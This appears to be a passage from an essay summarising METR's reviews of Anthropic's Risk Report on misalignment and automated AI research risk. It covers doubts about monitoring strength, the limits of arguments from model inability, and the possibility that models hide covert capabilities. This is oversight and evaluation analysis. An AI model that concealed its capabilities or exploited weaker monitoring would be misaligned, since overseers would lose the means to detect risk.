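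*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based partly on examples withheld from the public version. The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

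An argument from inability doesn't require 300,000 clean actions, because a model that can't carry out an attack won't do so however many chances it gets. But the argument holds only for models with the same limits. The limitations listed in Anthropic's report include the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and that capabilities change suddenly with scale. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different danger, from AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. An owner who drops review because an agent can't yet do a certain kind of damage should therefore test for that ability again before every model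 upgrade, whatever the old model's record.
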